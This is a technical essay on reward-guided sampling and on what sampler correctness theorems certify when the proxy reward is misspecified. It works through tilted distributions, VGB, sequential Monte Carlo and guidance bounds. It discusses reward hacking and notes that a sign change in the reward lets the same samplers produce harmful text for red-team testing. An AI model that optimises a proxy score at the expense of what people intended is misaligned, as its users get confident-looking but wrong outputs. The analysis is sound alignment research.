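# What sampler correctness guarantees certify when the reward is misspecified

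## Sampling from a distribution defined by a reward

Reward-guided sampling steers a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, towards outputs that people want. A designer supplies a reward function, which gives every possible output a score. An algorithm then draws outputs so that high-scoring ones come up more often than they would from the model alone. Some of these algorithms provably sample from a specified probability distribution, exactly or within a small error. The proof concerns the scores that the designer supplied, so it still holds when the reward is misspecified, meaning that it ranks or weighs some outputs differently from how people would.

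### One prompt and three responses

Suppose someone asks a pretrained language model for the capital of Australia. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chooses gives the probability of the whole response. This pretrained model is the reference model, and π_ref(y) is the probability it gives to response y.

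A second program, the proxy reward r̂, scores finished responses. It might be a neural network trained on human ratings, another language model acting as a judge, or a few lines of code. In the example below, r̂ gives higher scores to more cheerful responses because the people who rated its training examples liked cheerful answers. The model in this example has only three possible responses, to keep the arithmetic simple.

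| Response | π_ref | r̂ | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.60 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| "I'm not sure." | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| "Great question! It's Sydney." | 0.10 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The last two columns show the tilted distribution, which is the usual target for this kind of sampling. To get it, multiply each reference probability by the exponential of the score over β, then divide by the total Z so that the results sum to one:

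π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses y.

At β = 1 the three weights are 1.63, 0.30 and 0.74, and Z is 2.67. The setting β, the temperature, controls how strongly the reward reweights the model, and a smaller β means a stronger tilt. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes: the reference model unchanged at one end, and at the other plain maximisation of the reward among the responses that the reference model can produce. (That paper defines β the other way up, so that larger means stronger, and it is not alone in this.)

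The method is not limited to text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the same tilt to generators that turn random noise into a finished sample in a few steps.

### Where the formula comes from

The exponential is the solution to an optimisation problem. Maximising average reward alone produces a model that gives its single top-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

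That penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: draw responses from the new distribution q, work out for each how many times likelier it is under q than under π_ref, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q ever produces something that π_ref never would. The objective is then

J(q) = E_q[r̂(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref),

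where E_q is the average over responses drawn from q. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(q) = −β · E_q[log q(y) − log π_ref(y) − r̂(y)/β].

By the definition of π̂, the sum log π_ref(y) + r̂(y)/β equals log π̂(y) + log Z. Substituting,

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π̂).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π̂. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, provided Z is finite, which always holds for a finite number of responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. He also traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning before research on language models "largely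 rediscovered" it.

In the example with β = 1, the reference model has J = 0.80. A model that always answers "Canberra." gets 0.49, because the penalty cancels half the reward, and one that always answers "Sydney" gets −0.30. The tilted distribution gets the highest value, 0.98, which is log 2.67.

The last line of the derivation also shows that any distribution q falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence to the target. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this to treat reward maximisation under a KL penalty and approximate sampling from π̂ as one problem. An engineer can approach it by retraining the model's weights, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or by keeping the weights fixed and using a better sampling method at inference time.

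### Measuring the error, and why there is any

Guarantees often state the sampling error as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the target is the β = 0.5 column, with probabilities 0.43, 0.03 and 0.54, and an algorithm produces the three responses with probabilities 0.45, 0.03 and 0.52. The probability of any event, such as "the answer names Sydney" or "the answer has more than two words", differs by at most 0.02, so the total variation distance is 0.02. The reference model is 0.44 away from the same target. The largest difference is on the Sydney answer, which has probability 0.10 under the reference model and 0.54 under the target.

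Such a bound covers every event at once, including those nobody thought to test, but it is loose for rare events. If the target produces some harmful response once in a thousand draws, a sampler within 0.02 of the target might produce it twenty-one times in a thousand. In the example, the same bound guarantees that the sampler names Sydney at least 52% of the time.

The target for three responses can be computed by hand in a minute, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) describe a further obstacle in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The model generates text from left to right, while the reward depends on the finished response. To pick the first token with the right probability, an algorithm needs the average of exp(r̂/β) over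 everything the reference model might generate after it. The value function gives this average for each unfinished response. With an exact value function, token-by-token sampling draws from the target exactly, but computing one usually requires the same enormous sum.

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z over all responses. It draws a whole response from the reference model, keeps it with a probability proportional to its weight, and otherwise starts again. The trouble is the wait. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better if all it can do is draw whole responses and score them:

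- Let a response be H binary choices, all equally likely under the reference model.
- Hide a random set that makes up a fraction 10/C of the responses. Give its members reward 1 and everything else 0, with β set so that a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by C.
- For large C, the reference model puts at least 0.9 of its probability outside the hidden set and the target at most 0.1, so the two are at least 0.8 apart in total variation.
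- For some choice of hidden set, an algorithm that scores fewer than C/40 responses has at least a three-in-four chance of never meeting a hidden one. It then behaves as it would if no response earned any reward, and it cannot be close to the right answer in both cases.

The number of evaluations therefore has to grow in proportion to C, and C can be as large as 2^H.

Finding even one acceptable response can be computationally intractable. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, construct a case where generation is NP-hard (as hard as problems with no known efficient method) although checking an answer is easy. Feedback on unfinished responses can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. In their simplest example, the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros and the model picks each bit at random. For D = 20, generating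 whole strings and rejecting the wrong ones takes about 21 million model calls on average, compared with 40 when a perfect checker is used after every bit.

A perfect checker does not guarantee the right distribution. Suppose a model picks three uniformly random bits and the checker accepts any string with at least one zero. Seven strings qualify, so the target gives each a probability of 1/7. Checking bit by bit instead produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six with probability 1/8. Every output satisfies the constraint, but the total variation distance from the target is about 0.11.

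### What people wanted

The person who asked about Australia wanted the right city. The intended reward, r*, is the score a response would get if scoring matched what people wanted. (Rohatgi and colleagues use r* for the reward that the sampler receives, which is r̂ here.) There are two ways to understand r*.

r* can be read as a real function that nobody has written down, with r̂ as an estimate of it. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for learning rewards from human comparisons, assumes that such a function exists and that the chance a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their r* values. Differences of 0, 1 and 2 give chances of 50%, 73% and 88%. If that held, enough comparisons would reveal r* up to a constant. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which it does not hold. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.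 Annotators also differ in their preferences, and pairwise comparisons alone cannot show what mixture of views is behind the data.

On the other reading, r* is a convenience, because what people want may not fit any single function. For example, if three raters rank responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No assignment of numbers to A, B and C can reproduce this pattern, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. This probability depends on how one models annotators as random draws, so the result gives reason to suspect cycles in real pools but does not measure any actual pool.

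Even one person's preferences can fail to fit on a single scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and yet not find them equal, which a single scale cannot represent. The paper concludes that utility functions are at best approximate representations of preferences.

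*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls fitting one reward to a diverse population a fundamentally misspecified problem, in which the majority's preferences prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly says that training compresses differing judgements into one reward by an implicit voting rule rather than discovering a uniquely correct one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses a small set of reward functions, each with its own model.

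The second reading seems to describe people in general better. The first can still be adequate for a narrow task such as naming a capital city, where almost everyone who asks wants the same thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. The choice of reading affects what an error in the reward means. If r* exists, one could in principle estimate the gap between r̂ and r*, but if r* is a convenience, every statement about that gap depends on whose r* the analyst picked.

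A noisy score differs from one that measures the wrong thing. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time in two RLHF studies. Some of the disagreement is presumably noise, such as the same rater choosing differently on another day, and noise averages out as labels accumulate. Some will be real difference of opinion, which more labels won't remove. The raters' preference for cheerful answers in the example is consistent over time, so more ratings would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that models of human choice as rational apart from random slips leave out systematic deviations such as framing effects and loss aversion.

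A score can also be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that produces a bad output with small probability ε, where the true reward is −1 but the judge gives γ. The judge's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.004 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. At that ε, a hundred outputs sampled from the model would include no bad ones about nine times in ten. The judge would therefore usually appear accurate, but a strong enough tilt would put nearly all the probability on the bad outputs.

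### From code to consequences

Between a sampler's source code and its effect on people lie five claims:

1. The program implements the algorithm.
2. The algorithm's output matches the target distribution.
3. The target distribution scores well on the proxy reward.
4. A good proxy score means good behaviour by the intended reward.
5. Good behaviour on the tested prompts means safety in use.

A sampler guarantee concerns how closely an algorithm's output matches the target distribution. Showing that the code implements that algorithm requires separate evidence, because the two often differ. For example, Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires repeated runs of a fixed number of steps, while their experiments return the first complete response the procedure reaches.

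The target's high proxy score follows partly from the derivation. Since π̂ is the optimum, its average proxy reward is at least that of the reference model plus β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). In the example, the average rises from 0.80 under the reference model to 1.16 at β = 1 and 1.51 at β = 0.5. But the derivation only guarantees an improvement on the reference model, so if that model scores very poorly, the target may still score poorly.

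This mathematics does not show that optimising the proxy score produces the intended behaviour. The intended reward r* does not appear in the definition of π̂ or in the proof that π̂ is optimal, so replacing r* with its negative would change neither. Zhao and colleagues make use of this by running the same kind of sampler with a score for bad behaviour, to collect undesirable outputs for safety testing. A sampler's accuracy on questions about capitals also does not show that it is safe in use, because it is no evidence about what users will ask next or what they will do with the answers.

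Engineers have long called the two kinds of question involved verification and validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 formulation, in which verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" In its systems engineering guidance, NASA defines verification as proof of compliance with requirements, and validation as showing that a product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. According to NASA, engineers and technicians generally carry out verification tests under controlled conditions, whereas validation takes place under realistic or simulated conditions to determine whether the product suits typical users.

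The specification against which a sampler is proved correct is its target distribution, defined by a reference model, a proxy reward and a value of β. Verification means checking that the algorithm and code produce that distribution, while validation means asking whether anyone should want it. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction in machine learning. They separate choosing a target from sampling it, so a method can fail because its target does not capture what people prefer or because it poorly approximates a target that does.

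Researchers can start validating the reward before any sampling, for instance by comparing experts' grades of outputs with the proxy's. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the choice of outputs to grade matters a great deal, because the base model's typical outputs rarely include the few that the proxy overrates. They therefore propose grading outputs drawn from a distribution that gives more weight to those the optimised model might favour.

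## What sampler theorems prove

The guarantees below differ mostly in what they assume the algorithm knows about unfinished responses. Most assume it can look up the exact score of a finished response.

### Drawing whole responses

Rejection sampling on whole responses doesn't require any information about unfinished text. For the question about Australia's capital at β = 0.5, the Sydney answer has the largest weight exp(r̂/β), so the algorithm keeps it whenever the model produces it. It keeps "Canberra." 13.5% of the time and "I'm not sure." 1.8% of the time. The responses it keeps follow the tilted distribution exactly, and it needs 5.4 draws on average to keep one.

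The same 5.4 is also the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model (0.54 to 0.10, for Sydney). Rohatgi and colleagues call this maximum the sequence-level coverage coefficient. In their version of the algorithm, Z is not known in advance and is estimated from a first batch of draws. If the algorithm has kept nothing after a fixed number of attempts, it returns an ordinary draw from the reference model. They prove that the output's distribution is within total variation distance ε of the target after a number of draws proportional to the coverage coefficient, times logarithmic factors.

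Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% therefore less than doubles the work, but increasing the output length can add far more. In Botta and colleagues' example, where only a string of H zeros is acceptable, the coverage coefficient is 2^H, although the ratio at each bit is only 2.

### Choosing one token at a time

A sampler can take advantage of the small ratio at each token if it has the exact value function V, the average weight of a prefix's possible completions. The rule for the next token is

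π̂(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix).

Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of a response y shows that this is exact. Every V cancels except the first and the last. The first is Z, and the last is exp(r̂(y)/β), because a finished response has nothing left to average over. The product is therefore π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, which is the target. The running time now grows with H times the largest per-token ratio, which can be exponentially less than before.

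In practice, developers train a network to predict V, typically by having the reference model complete many partial responses and fitting the network to the completions' weights. We call this estimate the guide and write it Ṽ.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a slightly wrong guide does a lot of damage. A response is a string of H letters, and the reference model picks each letter uniformly from a, b and c. The weight is 1 for strings without a c and 0 for all others. (Their results cover any non-negative weight on finished responses, including exp(r̂/β) and yes-or-no rules like this one.) The target is then uniform over strings of a's and b's. For a prefix of h letters without a c, V is (2/3)^(H−h), the chance that the remaining letters also avoid c. Suppose the guide is correct except when the latest letter is an a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

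The token-by-token sampler with this guide never picks c. It picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of the target's 1/2, which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1. Over H letters, the surplus of a's grows in proportion to εH, while the random spread in their number grows only as √H. The total variation distance is therefore of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000.

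Every string this sampler produces still avoids c and earns the full reward. Someone monitoring only the average reward would see a perfect score at any length.

Errors do not build up like this if the guide is the exact value function of some other reward. Token-by-token sampling then draws exactly from that reward's tilted distribution, and the distance between this distribution and the original target depends only on how much the two rewards differ. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why guides that are consistent by construction seem to work better in practice than guides fitted by regression.

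### A random walk that can delete

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for problems of approximate counting. VGB starts with an empty response and repeats one step:

- With probability 1/2, do nothing.
- Otherwise, either delete the last token or add a new one, choosing at random in proportion to weights. Deletion has weight Ṽ(prefix). Adding a particular token has weight π_ref(token | prefix) · Ṽ(prefix + token).

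An empty response has nothing to delete, and a complete response allows only deletion. For complete responses, the algorithm sets Ṽ to the true weight exp(r̂/β) instead of using an estimate.

In the example with ε = 0.1, when the walk is in the middle of a string and the latest letter is a b, it has a 49% chance of deleting that b, a 27% chance of adding an a and a 24% chance of adding another b. If the latest letter is an a, the chance of deletion rises to 51%. The walk adds too many a's, but it also deletes them more often.

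These two effects cancel exactly in the long run. Let S(u) be the sum of the weights of all moves available from a prefix u, and suppose the walk is at u with probability proportional to π_ref(u) · S(u). The flow from u to an extension c and the flow back are then both proportional to π_ref(c) · Ṽ(c). Since the flows balance for every such pair, these probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. At a complete response y the only move is deletion, so S(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β), and the walk visits y in proportion to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). Errors in the guide therefore change how much time the walk spends on unfinished text, but not the proportions among complete responses, which match the target.

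The remaining question is how long the walk takes to settle down. The main theorem (Theorem 4.1) has two assumptions. The exact weight of every complete response must be available, and for every unfinished prefix the guide must be within a factor of 1 + ε of V, in either direction. Then, after about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) steps, up to further logarithmic factors:

- the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H);
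- given that it is, the response comes from a distribution within total variation δ of the target.

If the walk stops at an unfinished response, the sampler runs it again. About H runs suffice, for a total of roughly H³ steps. A known modification reduces this total to H².

The ε here does not have to be small. A guide that is wrong by a factor of two at every prefix increases the bound on the number of steps sixteenfold, and δ can still be made arbitrarily small. Rohatgi and colleagues explain in Remark 4.2 that with exact access to the final weight, the output converges to the target even if the guide's error never shrinks, and that convergence is impossible without such access. So the "imperfect process verifiers" of the paper's title are imperfect at scoring partial responses. The score of the finished response defines the target, and the theorem does not allow for any error in that score.

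A second theorem does not need the exact final weight and requires the guide to be accurate only on average over the target, but its conclusion is weaker. For all but a fraction δ of draws from the target, VGB gives the response at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its probability under the target. Applying this theorem to the intended reward, with r̂ as an imperfect estimate of the final score, would require assuming that r̂ is close to r* on the responses that people want, which is the point in doubt.

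Even for the supplied reward, it is unclear how often trained guides satisfy these conditions. The paper shows that some more natural-looking conditions, such as a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value, are not enough for any efficient algorithm. It leaves open when standard training produces a good enough guide.

### What the VGB experiments measured

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks where a program can check the final answer. On the a-b-c task with a trained guide, VGB had a lower KL divergence to the target than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage was larger on longer strings. Both methods used the true reward at the last position, so both produced only valid strings.

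In another test, they trained a small language model on balanced brackets, 80% of them square, then had it complete a string that began with sixteen round ones. They compared VGB with methods that generate several candidate blocks of text at a time and pick among them. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

In a third task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token-by-token sampling. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of test cases that were distinct.

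Only one experiment measured a quality that the reward did not define. The task was to write English without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini compared the results for coherence, preferring VGB's sentences across a broad range of settings. Faithful sampling has this benefit because its target keeps the reference model's fluency wherever the rule allows. But a program can check for the letter "e" without error, so the experiment does not test what happens when the rule is wrong.

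### Many partial responses at once

Sequential Monte Carlo is an older family of methods that keeps a set of partial responses, called particles, and extends them in parallel. After each token, it weights each particle by the ratio of the guide's new value to its old one. It then redraws the set in proportion to these weights, which duplicates promising particles and drops poor ones. In the twisted version that Zhao and colleagues use, the guide is a set of learned "twist functions", and the last step uses the true weight of the finished response.

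Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average whatever the twist functions are. That does not make the samples exact for a limited number of particles, but it does provide a way to measure how inexact they are. The average of the logarithm of the estimate is never above log Z, because the logarithm is concave. For a bound on the other side, Zhao and colleagues take one exact draw from the target, place it among the particles and make sure that a copy of it survives every redraw. The average log estimate is then never below log Z. If q is the distribution of a response drawn from the final particles, the gap between the two bounds is at least

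KL(q ‖ π̂) + KL(π̂ ‖ q).

A small gap therefore proves that the samples are close to the target in both directions. The second direction matters because the divergence in that direction is large when a sampler misses part of the target altogether. But the method needs that one exact draw, which can be hard to get.

In one of their tests, the target distribution was GPT-2 Medium's reviews beginning "I bought this", reweighted by a classifier's probability that the review gave one star. A sampler using their best twist functions had divergences from this target of 0.55 and 0.47 in the two directions, compared with 1.04 and 0.87 for a model fine-tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These divergences measure distance from a target that the classifier helps define, and they would be calculated the same way if the classifier were bad at recognising one-star reviews.

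Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved a bound for a given number of particles N. Let A be the largest per-token ratio between target and reference model, and let D bound the chi-square divergence (an average squared relative difference) between the exact distribution over prefixes and the one that the guide implies. Then the total variation distance from the target is at most

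√(H² · A · (D + 1) / N).

With H = 64, A = 2 and D = 1, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million particles. With 32 particles the bound is above 22, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. The theorem shows how the error scales, but finding its size at practical settings requires measurement.

Golowich and colleagues made such measurements with 32 particles on a task where they could sample the target directly, and found that sampling error was smaller when the guide was more accurate. They then tested mathematics problems, where the final reward is whether the answer is correct. Sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in a standard benchmark. But on ten problems they examined closely, guides with a larger divergence often led to more correct answers. They suspect that a sharper guide is better at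 eliminating wrong partial solutions, though it also eliminates some right ones. If so, a sampler can become more useful while getting further from its target, even when the right reward defines that target.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, start from the observation that deployed reward models are never exact. The Bellman error is the gap between the guide's value for a prefix and the average of its values one step later. If this error is at most of order 1/T for a response of T steps, they prove that sequential Monte Carlo needs time polynomial in T, where it could otherwise need exponential time. They also prove that a single particle without any correction cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the guide is perfect. As in the other papers, the guide equals the given score at the final step by definition, so the theorems allow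 approximate scores for partial responses but assume that the final score is the right target.

### Drafts from a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, avoid the guide and save time in another way. A small model drafts n candidates for the next step of reasoning. The algorithm then picks one with probability proportional to

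exp(r̂/β) · π_large / π_small,

where the ratio corrects for the fact that the drafts came from the wrong model. With enough drafts, the result approaches the tilted distribution of the large model. Their theorem puts KL(target ‖ output) at or below ε as long as

n ≥ [(χ² + 1) · exp(2R/β) − 1] / (e^ε − 1).

Here R is the largest possible reward and χ² is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the small one. The small model must also give some probability to everything the large one might generate, and the ratio between the two models' probabilities must be bounded.

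The exponential makes the required number of drafts very large. In the experiments, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, so exp(2R/β) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁸ drafts, even if the two models are identical. The paper reports results for 16 and 64. Far fewer drafts than the theorem requires may be enough in practice, though the theorem does not explain why. With 16 drafts, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 51.1%, compared with 52.6% when the large model itself produced the drafts.

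The full algorithm also falls back to the large model when the chosen draft scores too low, and the KL bound does not cover this version. For this version, Geuter and colleagues prove a limit in terms of the intended reward, which they call the golden reward. As n grows, the output's average golden reward approaches that of the tilted distribution. The tilt still comes from the supplied reward, so if the tilted distribution has a low average golden reward, the output's average converges to the same low value.

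### Regret is measured against the supplied reward

Some guarantees are bounds on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value of an objective. This can sound like a promise about the quality of the responses. The objective here is J, the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty, and by the derivation of the tilt the shortfall of a distribution q is

J(π̂) − J(q) = β · KL(q ‖ π̂).

A regret bound of this kind is thus β times a bound on sampling error. Rohatgi and colleagues use the identity in an example with H random bits, where each 1 adds 1/H to the reward and β = 1/H. The target makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.73. If the guide's values arrive one token too late to inform the current choice, token-by-token sampling reproduces the reference model's fair coin flips. J is then 0.50, while the optimum is 0.62. The regret of 0.12 is exactly β times the KL divergence.

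For the question about Australia at β = 1, a model that always answers "Canberra." has a regret of 0.49, and a perfect sampler has a regret of 0. Anyone choosing between the two on regret alone would choose the sampler, even though it wrongly names Sydney 28% of the time.

### The theorems hold for any reward

Each of these proofs starts with an arbitrary scoring function and shows that, under conditions such as boundedness, coverage and an accurate guide, the output is close to the distribution the function defines. None of them assumes that the reward represents something people want, so the results hold equally for good and bad rewards and can't be used to tell which kind one has.

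Suppose the intended reward for the Australian question is 2 for "Canberra.", 1 for "I'm not sure." and 0 for Sydney. At β = 1, the tilted distribution for this reward gives Sydney a probability of about 2%, compared with 28% under the cheerful proxy. The same theorem, with the same δ, applies to a sampler for either distribution. The two distributions are 0.26 apart in total variation, so a sampler within δ of the proxy's target is at least 0.26 − δ from the intended one. Running the sampler longer reduces δ but doesn't change the distance between the two targets.

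The conditions do depend on the reward, because coverage depends on how far the target is from what the reference model already does. But that distance doesn't indicate whether the change is an improvement. If a reward favors harmful text that the reference model almost never writes, coverage is poor and sampling from the target can take impractically long. The same is true of a reward that favors unusually good answers.

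Zhao and colleagues, who used twisted Monte Carlo to draw undesirable outputs for testing, acknowledge in their impact statement that techniques for sampling harmless text could, "with a single sign change", produce harmful text.

### Two senses of "reward hacking"

"Reward hacking" often means that a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) study image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. They instead use the term when guidance raises the reward but makes the images less faithful to the distribution the generator learned. They compare the generator's output with the exact tilted distribution, so reward hacking in this sense is a kind of sampling error.

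They trace it to a common shortcut. Exact guidance needs, at each step, the average of exp(r̂/β) over all the finished pictures that might follow, which is the value function again. Most implementations estimate this average from a few samples, sometimes only one. The guidance depends on the logarithm of the average, and with one sample that logarithm is just r̂/β for the sampled picture. The algorithm therefore follows the average reward instead of the logarithm of the average of exp(r̂/β).

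Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the consequences for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a reward of −(x − a)² that is highest at a point a. Let s = σ²/β. In one dimension:

| | Exact tilt | One-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | σ² / (1 + 2s) | σ² · exp(−2s) |
| Shift of the mean from μ towards a, at s = 1 | 67% of the way | 108% of the way |
| Variance at s = 1 | 33% of σ² | 14% of σ² |

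The one-sample method overshoots the best point and produces outputs that are too similar. Adding samples helps very slowly, because the result with k samples stays within a distance of order √(log k) of the one-sample result. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, the paper derives a damping schedule, which weakens the reward during generation and recovers the exact tilt without extra computation.

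A different failure appears when the distribution has separate clusters. Suppose two clusters are equally likely and well separated, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty R from everything in one of them. The exact tilt puts probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)) on the better cluster. Because the reward is flat within each cluster, sample-based guidance gets no signal and lands in the better cluster half the time, however many samples it uses. Running the generator n times and keeping the best result raises this to 1 − 2^(−n). At R/β = 2, the exact tilt gives 88%, while three runs give 87.5% and ten give 99.9%.

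The same pattern shows up in a test on a two-dimensional checkerboard, with a reward that peaks at one point. Dandapanthula and Boffi report the mean reward and the spread of the samples (the sum of the variances in the two directions):

| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, 1 sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, 8 samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 with guidance | 0.914 | 0.520 |
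| Best-of-4 with guidance | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damped guidance | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Best-of-4 has the highest reward, which counts against it by the paper's standard because its reward is above the exact tilt's and its spread is less than a quarter as large. Damping brings both its reward and its spread close to those of the exact tilt.

The correction would work equally well if the reward peaked in the wrong place. The exact tilt would then concentrate around the wrong point, and so would the damped sampler's output. Removing all reward hacking in Dandapanthula and Boffi's sense can therefore still leave plenty of reward hacking in the usual sense, where samples score well on a misspecified reward but aren't what the designer wanted.

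Their pictures can make the two problems hard to tell apart. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance of the image model FLUX.1 washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. Most people would prefer the second picture. The improvement comes from the reference model, which has learned that foxes are orange and keeps more influence under damping. The reward still scores a bluer fox higher, and at a small enough β the exact tilt would favour one too.

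## What theory says when the reward is wrong

The sampler theorems do not establish how much intended reward a sampler loses when r̂ differs from r*. Other results include r* explicitly. Some put an upper bound on this loss, and others show that no algorithm can avoid it.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let q be the distribution a sampler actually produces and π̂ the tilted distribution for the proxy reward. Let π* be the tilted distribution for the intended reward, with the same reference model and the same β. The intended reward lost by producing q instead of π* is

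E_π\*[r\*] − E_q[r\*] = (E_π\*[r\*] − E_π̂[r\*]) + (E_π̂[r\*] − E_q[r\*]).

The second bracket, the sampling term, is at most R times the total variation distance between q and π̂ if r* lies between 0 and R. This is because the distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn π̂ into q, and each unit moved lowers the expected value of r* by at most R. The first bracket, the misspecification term, doesn't contain q, so improving the sampler can't reduce it.

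For rewards between 0 and 1, a sampler within 0.01 of its target loses at most 0.01 in expected reward from sampling error, but it can still lose almost 1 from misspecification.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, prove a bound of this form on the loss relative to the best possible policy, for methods that draw N responses and choose one by weight. The first term is 2R times the total variation distance between the algorithm's output and its target. The other terms depend on the proxy's error and on how far the target is from the reference model, so matching the target more closely does not reduce them.

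### When the reward is nearly right everywhere

There is one easy case in which a sampler guarantee carries over to the intended reward. Suppose r̂ is within ε of r* on every response, and take any event A, such as "the answer names Sydney", with probability p under π*. Replacing r* by r̂ multiplies each response's weight by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). At worst, every response in A gains the largest factor and every other response gets the smallest. The odds p/(1 − p) then grow by a factor of k = exp(2ε/β), and the new probability of A is

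kp / (1 − p + kp).

The increase over p is largest when p = 1/(1 + √k), where it equals

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1) = tanh(ε/2β).

The total variation distance between π̂ and π* is at most tanh(ε/2β), so a sampler within δ of π̂ is within δ + tanh(ε/2β) of π*. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1.

Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove the general inequality behind this. They measure the distance between two distributions by the logarithm of the largest factor by which the relative odds of two events can differ between them. Total variation is at most tanh of a quarter of that distance. Some pairs of distributions reach this bound, so improving it requires knowing more about the error.

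The bound depends only on the ratio of ε to β:

| ε/β | Largest possible distance between the tilts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

The distance between two distributions is at most 1, so the bounds in the last two rows guarantee almost nothing. At the β of 0.05 that Geuter and colleagues used, the reward must be accurate to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 to guarantee that the two tilts are within 0.10 of each other. If the reward is off by 0.2, the bound is 0.96.

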